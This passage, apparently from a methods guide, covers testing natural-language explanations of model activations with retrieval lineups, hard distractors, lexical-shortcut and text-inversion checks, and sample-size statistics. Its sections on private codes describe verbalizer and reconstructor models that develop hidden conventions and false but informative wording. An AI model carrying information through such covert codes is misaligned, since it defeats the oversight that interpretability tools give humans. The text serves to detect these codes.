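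*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows most of this procedure on a large scale. The task is to find a scientific paper whose idea could solve a problem in a different field. Each of 1,300 problems comes with one right paper and 150 distractors: 50 on the problem's own topic, 50 on the right paper's topic and 50 on neither. A language model rated how useful each candidate would be on a scale from 0 to 3, and only candidates rated 0 or 1 became distractors. Its ratings agreed closely with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best of eleven existing search systems put the right paper in its top ten for 26% of the problems, compared with 7% by chance. A large language model that reranked the same candidates did so for 81%. Most of the problems therefore had a findable answer, and the low scores were mainly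 due to the search systems.

### Why the mining model should not be the reader

An embedding model that ignores numbers will embed two passages close together if they differ only in their dates. If this model is used to mine the distractors, the lineups will be full of such pairs, and the same model will be unable to tell them apart if it is also the reader. A different reader might find the same lineups easy. The model's score would mostly reflect the differences it fails to detect, and comparing it with other readers would be unfair to it.

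Using a separate model for mining reduces this problem. Jung and colleagues pooled candidates from three search systems, none of which was among the eleven they tested. They rebuilt the pools three times, leaving out a different search system each time, and had the new candidates judged in the same way. No tested system's share of right papers in the top ten changed by more than 4 percentage points, and the ranking stayed much the same. This is a good check for explanations too, because it shows whether a result depends on which systems picked the distractors.

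For NLAs, if the reconstructor is the reader, the mining model shouldn't be the reconstructor or the model under study. A general text-embedding model applied to the source texts is a better choice, even when the candidates are activations.

Mining can also give the answer away. If the tester takes the nine nearest neighbours of the source, the source is in the middle of the group, and a reader can do better than chance by picking the candidate that most resembles all the others. The tester can detect this with the shuffled-evidence floor, and can avoid it by finding a group of ten similar passages and then choosing one at random as the source.

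### Two retrieval studies with harder distractors

Two studies from 2026 show what close distractors do to scores in other fields. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, had models match captions to photographs. They took 5,000 images from Flickr30k, a collection in which people have described each photograph, and used one caption per image. For each caption they found the 24 most similar captions of other images, using a text-embedding model that was not among the four systems under test. The images that belonged to those captions became the distractors. On 1,000 captions, with chance at 4%, the systems ranked the right image first this often:

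| System | Top-1 accuracy | Right image in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 80.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 | 67.3% | 84.4% |

The first three are statistically indistinguishable. A caption is a kind of explanation of an image, and people wrote these captions while looking at the right image. Even so, the best readers failed to pick out that image about a fifth of the time. An NLA description that gets 97% against random distractors is therefore not necessarily better than a human caption that gets 80% against close ones.

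The lineups probably caused some of the errors. Dutta and Kanungo acknowledge that a caption may fit several images in its lineup, and they show cases where the systems picked a wrong image that looked reasonable. The overlap in failures also suggests a problem with the lineups. Gemini Embedding 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 129 of the captions, compared with about 40 expected if their errors were independent. Dutta and Kanungo argue that ambiguous captions affect all the systems equally. In that case ambiguity wouldn't change the ranking, but the 80% figure would still be hard to interpret because nobody measured how well a careful person would do. The study also has no lineups with random distractors, so it doesn't show how much the mining lowered the scores.

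Dutta and Kanungo searched for similar captions, but this part of their design doesn't carry over to explanations. Searching for similar explanations would give two explanation methods different distractors, which could cause a difference in their scores. Searching for similar sources avoids this by giving both methods the same distractors.

In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify, from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) brain scans, which image or video a person had seen. The model converts brain activity into a vector in the space of CLIP, an existing model that embeds images, and ranks the candidates by their similarity to that vector. The researchers sorted the candidates into 40 clusters, such as portraits, trains and marine life. To make the task harder, they drew more of the distractors from the right answer's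 cluster, going from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100%, while keeping the number of candidates the same, at no more than 200.

They report that top-10 accuracy fell only moderately and stayed well above chance even when every distractor came from the same cluster. It helps to compare this with a decoder that always recognises the cluster but nothing else. With 200 candidates, its top-10 accuracy would be:

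| Share of distractors from the same cluster | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy of a decoder that knows only the cluster | 100% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 5% |

The last figure is chance. A real decoder also makes mistakes about the cluster, so its accuracy starts much lower and has less room to fall. A moderate decline therefore proves little by itself. The result at 100% is better evidence, because a decoder that knew only the cluster would be at chance there. But the clusters are broad. A decoder could beat chance among trains just by telling a freight train from a tram, so the result doesn't show that it recovers fine detail.

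The method carries over well to explanations. The tester keeps the sources, the explanations and the size of the lineup, and changes only the mix of distractors, so a fall in the score can only come from the mix. Khajehnejad and colleagues defined their clusters with CLIP, whose space the decoder also uses to rank candidates. A test of explanations should instead define its topics with a separate model.

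### The size and makeup of the pool

Adding candidates lowers accuracy even if they are no harder than the others, because each one is another opportunity to beat the right answer. For the topic-only explanation, with distractors that the tester draws at random from the 1,000 passages, the figures are:

| Candidates in the lineup | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
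| Top-1 accuracy | 99% | 92% | 65% | 44% | 5% |

A random pool of distractors becomes hard if it is large enough, because it will include some passages similar to the correct one by chance. When the pool is all 1,000 passages, the reader has to choose among 20 on the right topic.

The tester doesn't have to run every size separately. Khajehnejad and colleagues ranked the full pool once and calculated the expected accuracy for smaller pools, from 25 candidates to 10,000. If the right candidate has rank r among M, the probability that it comes first in a random lineup of N is the probability that none of the r − 1 better-ranked candidates is in the lineup:

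C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M − 1, N − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A source that ranks only 20th out of 1,000 would come first in 84% of random lineups of ten. The formula assumes that a candidate's score doesn't depend on which others are present. This is true of embedding models and reconstructors, but a language model that sees all the candidates at once may compare them with each other, so it needs a separate run for each size.

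Dividing accuracy by chance doesn't make pools of different sizes comparable. Jung and colleagues removed the 50 distractors on each problem's own topic, which left 101 candidates, and reported how many times better than chance each system was. The reranking language model reached 8.5 times chance in the smaller pool, which works out to an accuracy of about 84%. That is slightly better than its 81% in the full pool, which was about 12 times chance. The ratio fell because chance rose from 6.6% to 9.9%, which lowers the highest possible ratio from 15.1 to 10.1.

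This affects their conclusion, drawn from these ratios, that the task doesn't get easier without the same-topic papers. Removing those papers raises the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the best search system covers from about 21% to 29%, so by this measure the task does look easier. Replacing the 50 papers with 50 others would have kept the pool the same size and settled the question.

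The makeup of a pool can distort retrieval scores even more than its size. Khajehnejad and colleagues also ranked 12,819 images from seven datasets together, where chance for the top ten is 0.08%. For one dataset, Generic Object Decoding, the model reached 8.6%, more than a hundred times chance. But that dataset has only about 50 test images, so a decoder that identified the dataset and guessed among its images would have reached about 20%. The researchers warn that beating chance in the combined pool doesn't rule out that the model used cues to the dataset. An explanation consisting only of "computer code" would get the same advantage in a pool that mixes code with recipes and news.

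Lineup AUC doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it still depends on how the distractors are chosen. The topic-only explanation scores 0.99 with random distractors, whether there are two candidates or a thousand, but only 0.5 with distractors from the same topic.

### Reporting a curve

Since one score describes only one level of difficulty, testers should report scores at several levels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports them at two. It tests descriptions of features on texts where the feature is inactive, using both random texts and harder ones where a similar feature fires. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses sentences that closely resemble the right ones for a related purpose, to expose descriptions that are too broad.

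A full curve can show differences that a single easy test misses. Suppose each topic in the pool of 1,000 passages has four subtopics of five passages each. One explanation names only the topic, and another also names the subtopic. Each lineup has ten candidates, and the distractors can come from the source's topic or from other topics.

| Same-topic distractors out of nine | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
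| Names the topic | 100% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Names the topic and subtopic | 100% | 72% | 52% | 39% |

With no same-topic distractors, the two explanations are tied. With nine, the second is almost four times as accurate as the first. If the tester had used nine random distractors, the scores would have been 92% and 98%, and many people would have called the explanations about equally good.

For explanations of activations, a useful curve would have a point for each of the five levels, from random distractors to minimal edits, with the same sources and number of candidates throughout. Each point needs its own shuffled-evidence floor and the score of a reader who has the source. The reader's score shows how much of a decline comes from lineups becoming ambiguous. Adding the expected score of a topic-only explanation, as in the tables above, shows how much the real explanation conveys beyond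 the topic.

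## Detecting lexical shortcuts and private codes

Hard distractors test how much detail an explanation carries, but a reader can still find the source without using the explanation's meaning. The table lists the main shortcuts and how to check for them.

| Shortcut | Check | Sign of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Copied names and rare words | Rank the candidates by word overlap alone, mask the shared words, or use distractors that contain them too | Word overlap does about as well as the reader, or the reader's score drops |
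| Shared length or format | Rank the candidates by length alone, or borrow an explanation with the same format | Either one beats chance |
| Cues in the lineup itself | Run the test with the wrong explanation | The reader still beats chance |
| Text inversion | Have a language model describe the text without seeing any activation | Its description scores just as well |
| Private code | Paraphrase the explanation, or use a reader that never trained with the verbalizer | The score drops |

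### Names and rare words

A name that appears in both the explanation and the source is often enough to solve a lineup. To find out how often, the tester can replace the reader with BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 ignores meaning and word order. With the explanation as the query, a candidate's score is a sum over every word w that it shares with the explanation:

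score = Σ idf(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b·L/A)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the candidate, L is the candidate's length and A is the average length in the pool. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. If n of the N passages in the pool contain the word, then

idf(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)).

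When each shared word occurs once in a candidate of average length, the fraction in the first formula equals 1, so the score is the sum of the weights.

Suppose an explanation of the bakery sentence reads: "News item about a business on Mill Street. Equipment broke down, premises shut, lawsuit against a contractor." The pool has 1,000 passages averaging 21 words, and each candidate below has exactly 21. "Mill" occurs only in the source (weight 6.50), "street" and "contractor" occur in 20 passages each (3.89), and "broke" and "shut" occur in 40 each (3.21). Very common words don't count.

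| Candidate | Shared words | BM25 score | Score with "Mill Street" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (source): The bakery on Mill Street closed in March after its oven failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm. | Mill, Street | 10.39 | 0 |
| B: The florist by the station shut in June after the landlord doubled the rent, and the owner has moved to Leeds. | shut | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| C: A contractor broke a water main outside the library on Tuesday, and the local primary school sent all its pupils home. | contractor, broke | 7.10 | 7.10 |
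| D: The council has approved a new cycle lane along the river, and work on the first stretch will begin in April. | none | 0 | 0 |

BM25 ranks the source, the bakery text, first only because of the street name. When the tester masks "Mill Street" in the explanation and the candidates, BM25 ranks the water main first, and the bakery ties for last. A person given the masked explanation would still choose the bakery, because no other candidate involves a lawsuit.

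BM25's score over a whole test limits how much of the reader's score exact word matches can explain. If the reader is right in 90 of 100 lineups and BM25 in 70, the reader solved at least 20 of the 30 that BM25 got wrong. If BM25 also scores 90, the reader may still have understood the explanations, but the test gives no evidence of it.

A serious drawback of masking is that it also removes real content. The street is a true fact about the source, and if the distractors differed from the source only in the street, no reader could solve the lineup without it. A lower score after masking therefore shows that the masked words mattered, but not whether they mattered as information or merely as matching strings. If the score doesn't drop, the reader didn't need those words. Replacing a name with its category ("a street") keeps some of the meaning.

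Distractors with matched vocabulary avoid the problem by leaving the explanation intact. If candidate B were about a florist on Mill Street, BM25 would rank it above the bakery, because it would share both "shut" and the street name with the explanation. A reader who understood "lawsuit" would still choose the bakery. The tester can find such distractors by running BM25 with the source text as the query. BM25 shouldn't then be the baseline, for the same reason that a model used to mine distractors shouldn't be the reader.

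Paraphrasing the explanation or the candidates breaks up shared phrases but usually leaves names alone, so it complements masking. Paraphrasing matters most for readers that compare embeddings. For example, when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, these readers' gains were no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Length, format and cues in the lineup

A candidate can stand out regardless of the explanation. Length is the most obvious cue, and the tester can measure it directly. In Denamganaï's lineups, the true accounts were on average only 0.08 words longer than the distractors. Denamganaï also checked whether the reconstructor's output depended on length. Ranking the candidates by vector size alone gave a lineup AUC of 0.52, so length could not explain the results.

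The shuffled-evidence floor covers cues that nobody thought to measure. It depends on the reader and on the wording of the candidates. When Gemma's reconstructor read descriptions from Qwen's NLA, its floor was 0.323 with the original accounts and 0.699 after Denamganaï paraphrased the true ones. Given an explanation of the wrong conversation, the reader tended to prefer the distractors before the paraphrasing and the true account after it. A tester who changes the candidates therefore has to measure the floor again.

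The floor doesn't account for cues that the explanation and the source share. Suppose a verbalizer describes computer code in short bullet points and news in full sentences. A reader could learn to match bullet points with code. A randomly borrowed explanation would usually break this match, so the shortcut would count towards the normalised gain. To detect it, the tester can borrow an explanation from another item with the same format. If the source is the only candidate in the lineup with that format and the reader still picks it, the format or the general kind of text is enough to identify the source. The reader may legitimately have learned the kind of text from the explanation's meaning, so it makes sense to report this result beside the ordinary floor.

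Borrowed evidence also has to come from a different document. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a control for probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) that paired each probe's answer with the activation in the next row of the dataset. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document, so the control scored 0.163 when it should have been at chance. Pairing each answer with an activation half the dataset away brought the score down to chance.

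### Text inversion

BM25 detects word-for-word copying from the source, but text inversion is harder to spot when the verbalizer paraphrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs sometimes quoted whole sentences from the input. They argue that full inversion is impossible because the descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training activations came from longer texts. But partial inversion can still defeat a retrieval test, since one quoted sentence is enough to identify most sources.

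The basic check compares the verbalizer's description with one of similar length that an ordinary language model writes from the source text alone, without the activation. The tester runs both through the same lineups. If the text-only description scores as well, the retrieval score is not evidence that the verbalizer's description contains information beyond the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made a similar comparison for two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt for a language model that needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations at one layer. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The baseline was the same language model with the plain text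 and the question but no activations. Averaged over six kinds of question, the share of correct answers was:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to produce such scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct an input from its activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used every activation at a layer, the average score was again 64%. Reconstructions from a single activation, which is all an NLA reads, were less accurate, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on only about half of the question types. Text inversion therefore fully explains LIT's average score but only partly explains the scores of methods that read a single activation.

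A verbalizer can also add information from its own training. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on biographies of imaginary people with made-up countries, foods and sports. Neither Patchscopes nor LIT recovered any of these facts from its activations. The researchers then switched the setup, so that the verbalizer had been trained on the biographies and the model under study had not. A verbalizer that used only the activations should have scored zero, but the two methods gave the answers from the biographies 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer could only have learned those made-up answers from its own training.

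A verbalizer could easily inflate a retrieval score by adding its own knowledge to an explanation. For example, if it recovers a scientist's name from an activation, it might add the scientist's field, which would help the reader even if the model under study had never learned it. Li and colleagues suggest testing on knowledge specific to the model under study.

Activation oracles are language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations, and they have the same problem. Most of their training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation, so they get a lot of practice at text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tasks where text inversion couldn't help:

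- Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model starts writing it.
- Tell whether a chain of thought justifies an answer that the model switched to because the user preferred it, when the text never mentions the user.
- Identify what confuses a model about a logic puzzle with a missing piece of information.

The oracles were at or near chance on all three. On the arithmetic task, they kept giving the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The paper recommends that every evaluation of oracles include tasks like these and a run without activations.

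Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of these failures come from the scoring. On a task about detecting deference to the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher score when that was the correct answer, and its AUC was 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues also propose a way to write questions that resist text inversion. They have a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. A retrieval test with continuations as candidates could similarly keep only the lineups that a reader fails when given the source text but no explanation. Success on these lineups would be better evidence that the explanation adds something beyond the text.

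A stronger control keeps the text constant and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses sets of three versions of a base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers applied the base model's verbalizer to all three versions as each processed the same user message, and got three different answers, which text inversion can't explain. This would also work as a retrieval test with the secret words as the candidates. A description that only restated the message would leave the reader at chance.

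### Codes in the wording

An explanation can carry a private code in its exact wording, such as the order of its bullet points or the choice between two synonyms. Rewriting the explanation should then destroy the code but keep the meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructor still recovered the activations almost as well, and the small drop in quality didn't grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, worsened reconstruction much more. But both changes remove information, so the researchers don't count this drop as clear evidence of a hidden code. They do think a code could emerge with enough training. In early experiments without the first training stage on summaries, some runs produced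 garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Dingeto obtained similar results with the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction score here is 0 if the rebuilt vector is no closer to the right activation than to a random one, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
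| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words ("the", "of") | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor relies on the gist of a description rather than its specific wording. The paraphrase and synonym results support this. The collapse under masking adds little support, because removing every content word would destroy both the gist and any code based on particular words.

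The reconstructor did far worse, at 0.27, when given the input text instead of a description. Dingeto takes this as a sign that the descriptions do more than restate the input, but acknowledges that some of the gap arises because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions.

### Dingeto's claim-by-claim audit

Paraphrasing keeps an explanation's claims the same, so it can't show whether the reconstructor uses any particular claim. Dingeto tested this by having a language model replace one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description unchanged. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (95% interval 1.5–2.9%), 4.2% at 0.02, and 1.6% at 0.10.

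The edits have to be precise for this to work. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote the text around the claim. This inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The model used in the final audit made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a separate control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

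A claim can be true of the text and make no difference to the reconstructor, so the result doesn't mean that 98% of the claims are false. Many of the details may be missing from the activation. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist.

### Codes in the content

To look for private codes, Dingeto generated simple stories from templates so that their content was known exactly. Each story names a person, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small language models on the stories, took activations from a point in each story before the activity, and trained an NLA on those activations.

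In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and had her paint later. The reconstruction score was still 0.94, and changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10–0.14, so the reconstructor was relying on all three false words. "Paint" can't be a distorted report of something in the activation, because the activity comes later in the story and is unrelated to the earlier details.

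All five runs with standard training developed codes like this. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a reconstructor trained on none of that verbalizer's output. For the parts of the story with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to the new reconstructor being worse at using descriptions. Dingeto also found false but grounded wording in an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. There, 48% of the stated words were grounded but only 6% were true.

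These codes are compatible with Anthropic's finding that rewriting explanations does little harm to reconstruction. A paraphrase or French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror, so a reconstructor that associates mirrors with compasses can still use it. Surviving a paraphrase is therefore good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but almost none against a code in the content. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows that implausible descriptions can still support good reconstruction. They trained an NLA that began by writing implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a standard NLA, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

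A tester can use retrieval to detect both kinds of code by keeping the descriptions and lineups the same and replacing the co-trained reconstructor with an outside reader. If the outside reader does as well, the score doesn't depend on a private code. A lower score may be due to a code or just a weaker reader, which is why Dingeto's check that true claims stayed grounded is useful.

Denamganaï made this swap with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using lineups in which the distractors changed one or two claims. On Qwen's descriptions, the two reconstructors had almost the same normalised gain, with Qwen's own 0.3 percentage points lower. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor was 12.2 points higher. Denamganaï concludes that the Gemma pair shares conventions that an outside reconstructor misses, and that any conventions the Qwen pair shares give it no advantage.

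Alternatively, Gemma's reconstructor may simply be better at reading descriptions, since it did at least as well as the other reconstructor on both sets. Averaging the two home advantages cancels out any fixed difference in reading ability and leaves (−0.3 + 12.2)/2, or about 6 points, for the effect of training together. This rough estimate assumes that the effect is the same for both pairs. The advantage on Gemma's descriptions also reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, and the reversal remains unexplained. Testing a third reconstructor that had trained with neither verbalizer would help separate private codes from differences in reading ability.

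## How many test items are needed

The number of lineups a tester needs depends on the question. The table gives rough figures for three common ones.

| Question | Example | Lineups needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score above chance? | True accuracy of 30%, chance of 10% | About 25 |
| How precise is the score? | 90%, give or take 5 points | About 140 |
| Is one explanation method better than another? | 80% against 85% | About 470 if both methods face the same lineups, about 900 each if not |

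All of these figures assume that the lineups are independent of each other. They often aren't, and then the tester needs more.

### Beating chance

Suppose a reader gets five right out of 20 lineups with ten candidates each. A guesser would get two right on average, but could get five by luck. If chance is p, the probability of guessing at least k right out of n is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

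Five correct answers out of 20 give a one-sided p-value of 0.043, which is below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Four would give 0.133, so five is the lowest significant score.

The same formula gives the test's power, the probability of detecting a real effect, if chance accuracy is replaced with the reader's expected accuracy. A reader with a true accuracy of 30% gets at least five right 76% of the time, compared with 37% for a reader with a true accuracy of 20%. With 25 lineups, the pass mark rises to six and the power at 30% accuracy is 81%.

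Chance is the wrong baseline if readers can use clues in the lineups to find the answer without the right explanation. Suppose a reader scores 22% with borrowed explanations. At that accuracy, the reader would get five or more out of 20 right 46% of the time, so a score of five would not show that the right explanations helped. The 22% is also an estimate with its own error, so it is better to compare the right and borrowed explanations lineup by lineup, as when comparing two explanation methods.

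### How precise the score is

The usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p̂ measured on n lineups is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 18 right out of 20, this runs from 77% to 103%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the reader never fails.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, its limits are

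[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 450 of 500 | 87–92% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many lineups.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual interval for language-model tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this interval when samples are large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for tests with thousands of items but object to it for small ones. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval did well even with very few items. Since retrieval tests are usually small and the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, there is little reason to use the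 usual interval for them.

### Comparing two methods

Telling two good methods apart takes far more lineups. If each method has its own lineups, the number each one needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For true accuracies of 80% and 85%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

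Using the same lineups for both methods is more efficient, because a lineup that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other too. Let d be the share of lineups where exactly one method succeeds, and δ the difference in accuracy. The number of shared lineups is then

n = (z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²))² / δ².

| Share of lineups where the methods disagree | Shared lineups needed for 80% against 85% |
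|---|---|
| 5% (the minimum) | 155 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 15% | 469 |
| 20% | 626 |
| 29% (unrelated errors) | 908 |

Other standard versions of the formula give slightly different answers, from about 458 to 469 items for 15% disagreement. An error in guessing d matters much more. The tester can estimate d from a small pilot or the first part of the main run, then revise the sample size. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* covers this kind of adjustment for medical tests. The tester can count disagreements without looking at which method won them, so the revision doesn't favor either method.

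The sample size for a paired comparison is easy to get wrong with a power calculator. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tried five calculators and formulas on a comparison of two models scoring 65% and 60%, whose results had a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needed 1,028 items, but with three of the five, the natural shortcut of multiplying the output by one minus the correlation gave 515.

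For a score like lineup AUC, which isn't simply right or wrong, the tester computes the difference between the methods' scores on each item. If these differences have standard deviation s, the test needs about (2.8 × s/δ)² items to detect an average difference of δ.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two methods on the same right-or-wrong items. It ignores the lineups where both succeed or both fail, since these don't favor either method. If the methods are equally good, each should win about half of the rest. With b wins for one method and c for the other, the test statistic is

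χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

In this invented example, one method gets 160 of 200 lineups right and the other gets 170, but they could disagree often or rarely:

| | Frequent disagreement | Rare disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 150 | 158 |
| Only the first right | 10 | 2 |
| Only the second right | 20 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 28 |
| χ² | 3.33 | 7.14 |
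| p-value | 0.068 | 0.008 |

Both columns have the same accuracies, but the difference is significant only in the second. Readers therefore cannot run the test if a paper reports only 80% and 85%.

When disagreements are few, the version of the test matters. The exact version computes the p-value from coin-flip probabilities, and gives 0.099 and 0.013 for the two columns. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and found the exact version too conservative. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, and gives 0.071 and 0.007 here. In their scenarios, the false-positive rate never exceeded 5% with mid-p, and reached at most 5.4% with the simple χ² version.

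### Several lineups from one document

Testers often make several lineups from each document, for instance by describing activations at different positions. If a document has an unusual topic, all of its lineups may be easy, so they provide less information than the same number of lineups from separate documents.

Suppose every document supplies m lineups, each score has variance σ², and scores from the same document have correlation r. The variance of a document's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

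mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the m scores from one document were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². Correlation r between them multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of lineups by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent lineups. With m = 4 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 400 lineups from 100 documents are equivalent to about 160 independent ones. Adding more lineups from the same 100 documents soon helps very little. At this correlation, even a thousand per document would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent lineups in total.

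The effect can be large. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was about three times the value calculated without accounting for which questions shared a passage, so the variance was about nine times as large.

When comparing two methods, r is the correlation between the differences in their scores. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of models, 432 questions seemed enough to detect the gap between them. But the gap was concentrated in a few subjects, and after correcting for this, the number needed rose to 13,621. The correlation was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5 because each subject had about 859 questions.

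Lineups can also overlap without sharing a source. If a tester uses each of ten similar passages in turn as the source, with the others as distractors, the same texts appear in all ten lineups, so it is safer to treat the whole group as one document. Human readers add another kind of dependence when each person judges several items. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) uses the example of a listening study in which 177 people each judged the same six pairs of recordings. The 1,062 judgments came from only 177 people and six pairs.

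### Resampling by document

The design effect is useful for planning. For the final interval, it is usually easier to resample whole documents, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the D documents in the test, draw D at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the lineups of every drawn document together, and compute the score.
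3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two methods, the tester scores both on the same draw and records the difference. The same works for the normalised gain if the tester also recomputes the floor on each draw. Treating the floor as a known number would make the interval too narrow. Denamganaï resamples conversations for this reason, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

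Some tests in Denamganaï's paper lack this precaution. The significance tests about hints that changed a model's answers use a separate difference for each lineup, but the 388 lineups came from only 77 questions. If r were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 130 independent lineups, so the p-values are probably too small.

The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of documents. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. If every lineup is answered correctly, every bootstrap draw scores 100% and the interval has no width.

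### Score ceilings

If two methods both score close to 100%, few lineups can show a difference between them. For example, Lek and colleagues' two NLAs for Gemma each failed on only 19 of 500 documents.

Harder distractors can help more than extra lineups. In the earlier example with 1,000 passages, the topic-only explanation scored 92% against random distractors, and the one that added the subtopic scored 98%. If each method is tested on its own lineups, detecting that difference takes about 200 lineups per method. With distractors from the source's own topic, the scores were 10% and 39%, and about 30 lineups per method would be enough.

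### Variation between explanations and readings

A verbalizer that samples its words writes a different description each time, and a language-model reader may choose differently when it reads the same description again. Suppose a test has n documents with K explanations each, and the reader reads every explanation R times. The variance of the average score is

(V_document + V_explanation/K + V_reading/(KR)) / n.

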